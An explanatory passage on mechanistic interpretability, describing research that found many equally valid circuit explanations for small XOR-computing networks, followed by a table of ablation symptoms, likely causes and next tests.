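Both methods always give the right answer, but they use different intermediate steps. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests could identify a single explanation of the network. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

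One neuron can have two interpretations, depending on the activation threshold we choose for "yes". Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, but with a threshold of 0.7, it detects that both are.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so swapping activations didn't settle the question either.

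Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the problem. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, since many of the explanations may differ only in a harmless extra neuron or in where someone draws a boundary. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so the explanations had few chances to fail. Still, some of the disagreement is real, because two different algorithms passed the same test. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

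This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, because they can use any explanation that makes the right predictions for the planned interventions. A claim about how the network really works needs an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. In the invented example, we could set the neuron to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and measure how the next layer responds. If it responds to 0.5 as it does to 0.9, the line at 0.3 is a better description of how the network uses the neuron. If it responds differently to all three, neither description is adequate.

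### Choosing the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation has no effect | Another component supplies the same information | Remove both together, and compare with random sets of the same size |
| Ablation has no effect | Later components make up for the loss | Repeat the ablation with the later components frozen at their normal activations |
| Ablation has no effect | The test inputs don't need the component, or accuracy hides the change | Use more varied inputs and measure the logit difference |
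| Ablation damages everything | The component supplies a constant or does work that every task needs | Replace it with its mean, then with its activation on an input that differs in one respect |
| The effect depends on the replacement value | Some replacements give later layers false information or values they never normally receive | Change the activation in small steps within its normal range |
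| A second ablation undoes the damage from the first | The first component was holding back the second | Test all four combinations of the two |
| Two methods disagree | They measure different things, such as the effect of one removal and an average over many | Work out what each result predicts for the same new intervention, then run it |
| Two methods disagree | Several explanations fit the network equally well | Find an intervention that separates them, and run both methods on networks with random weights |
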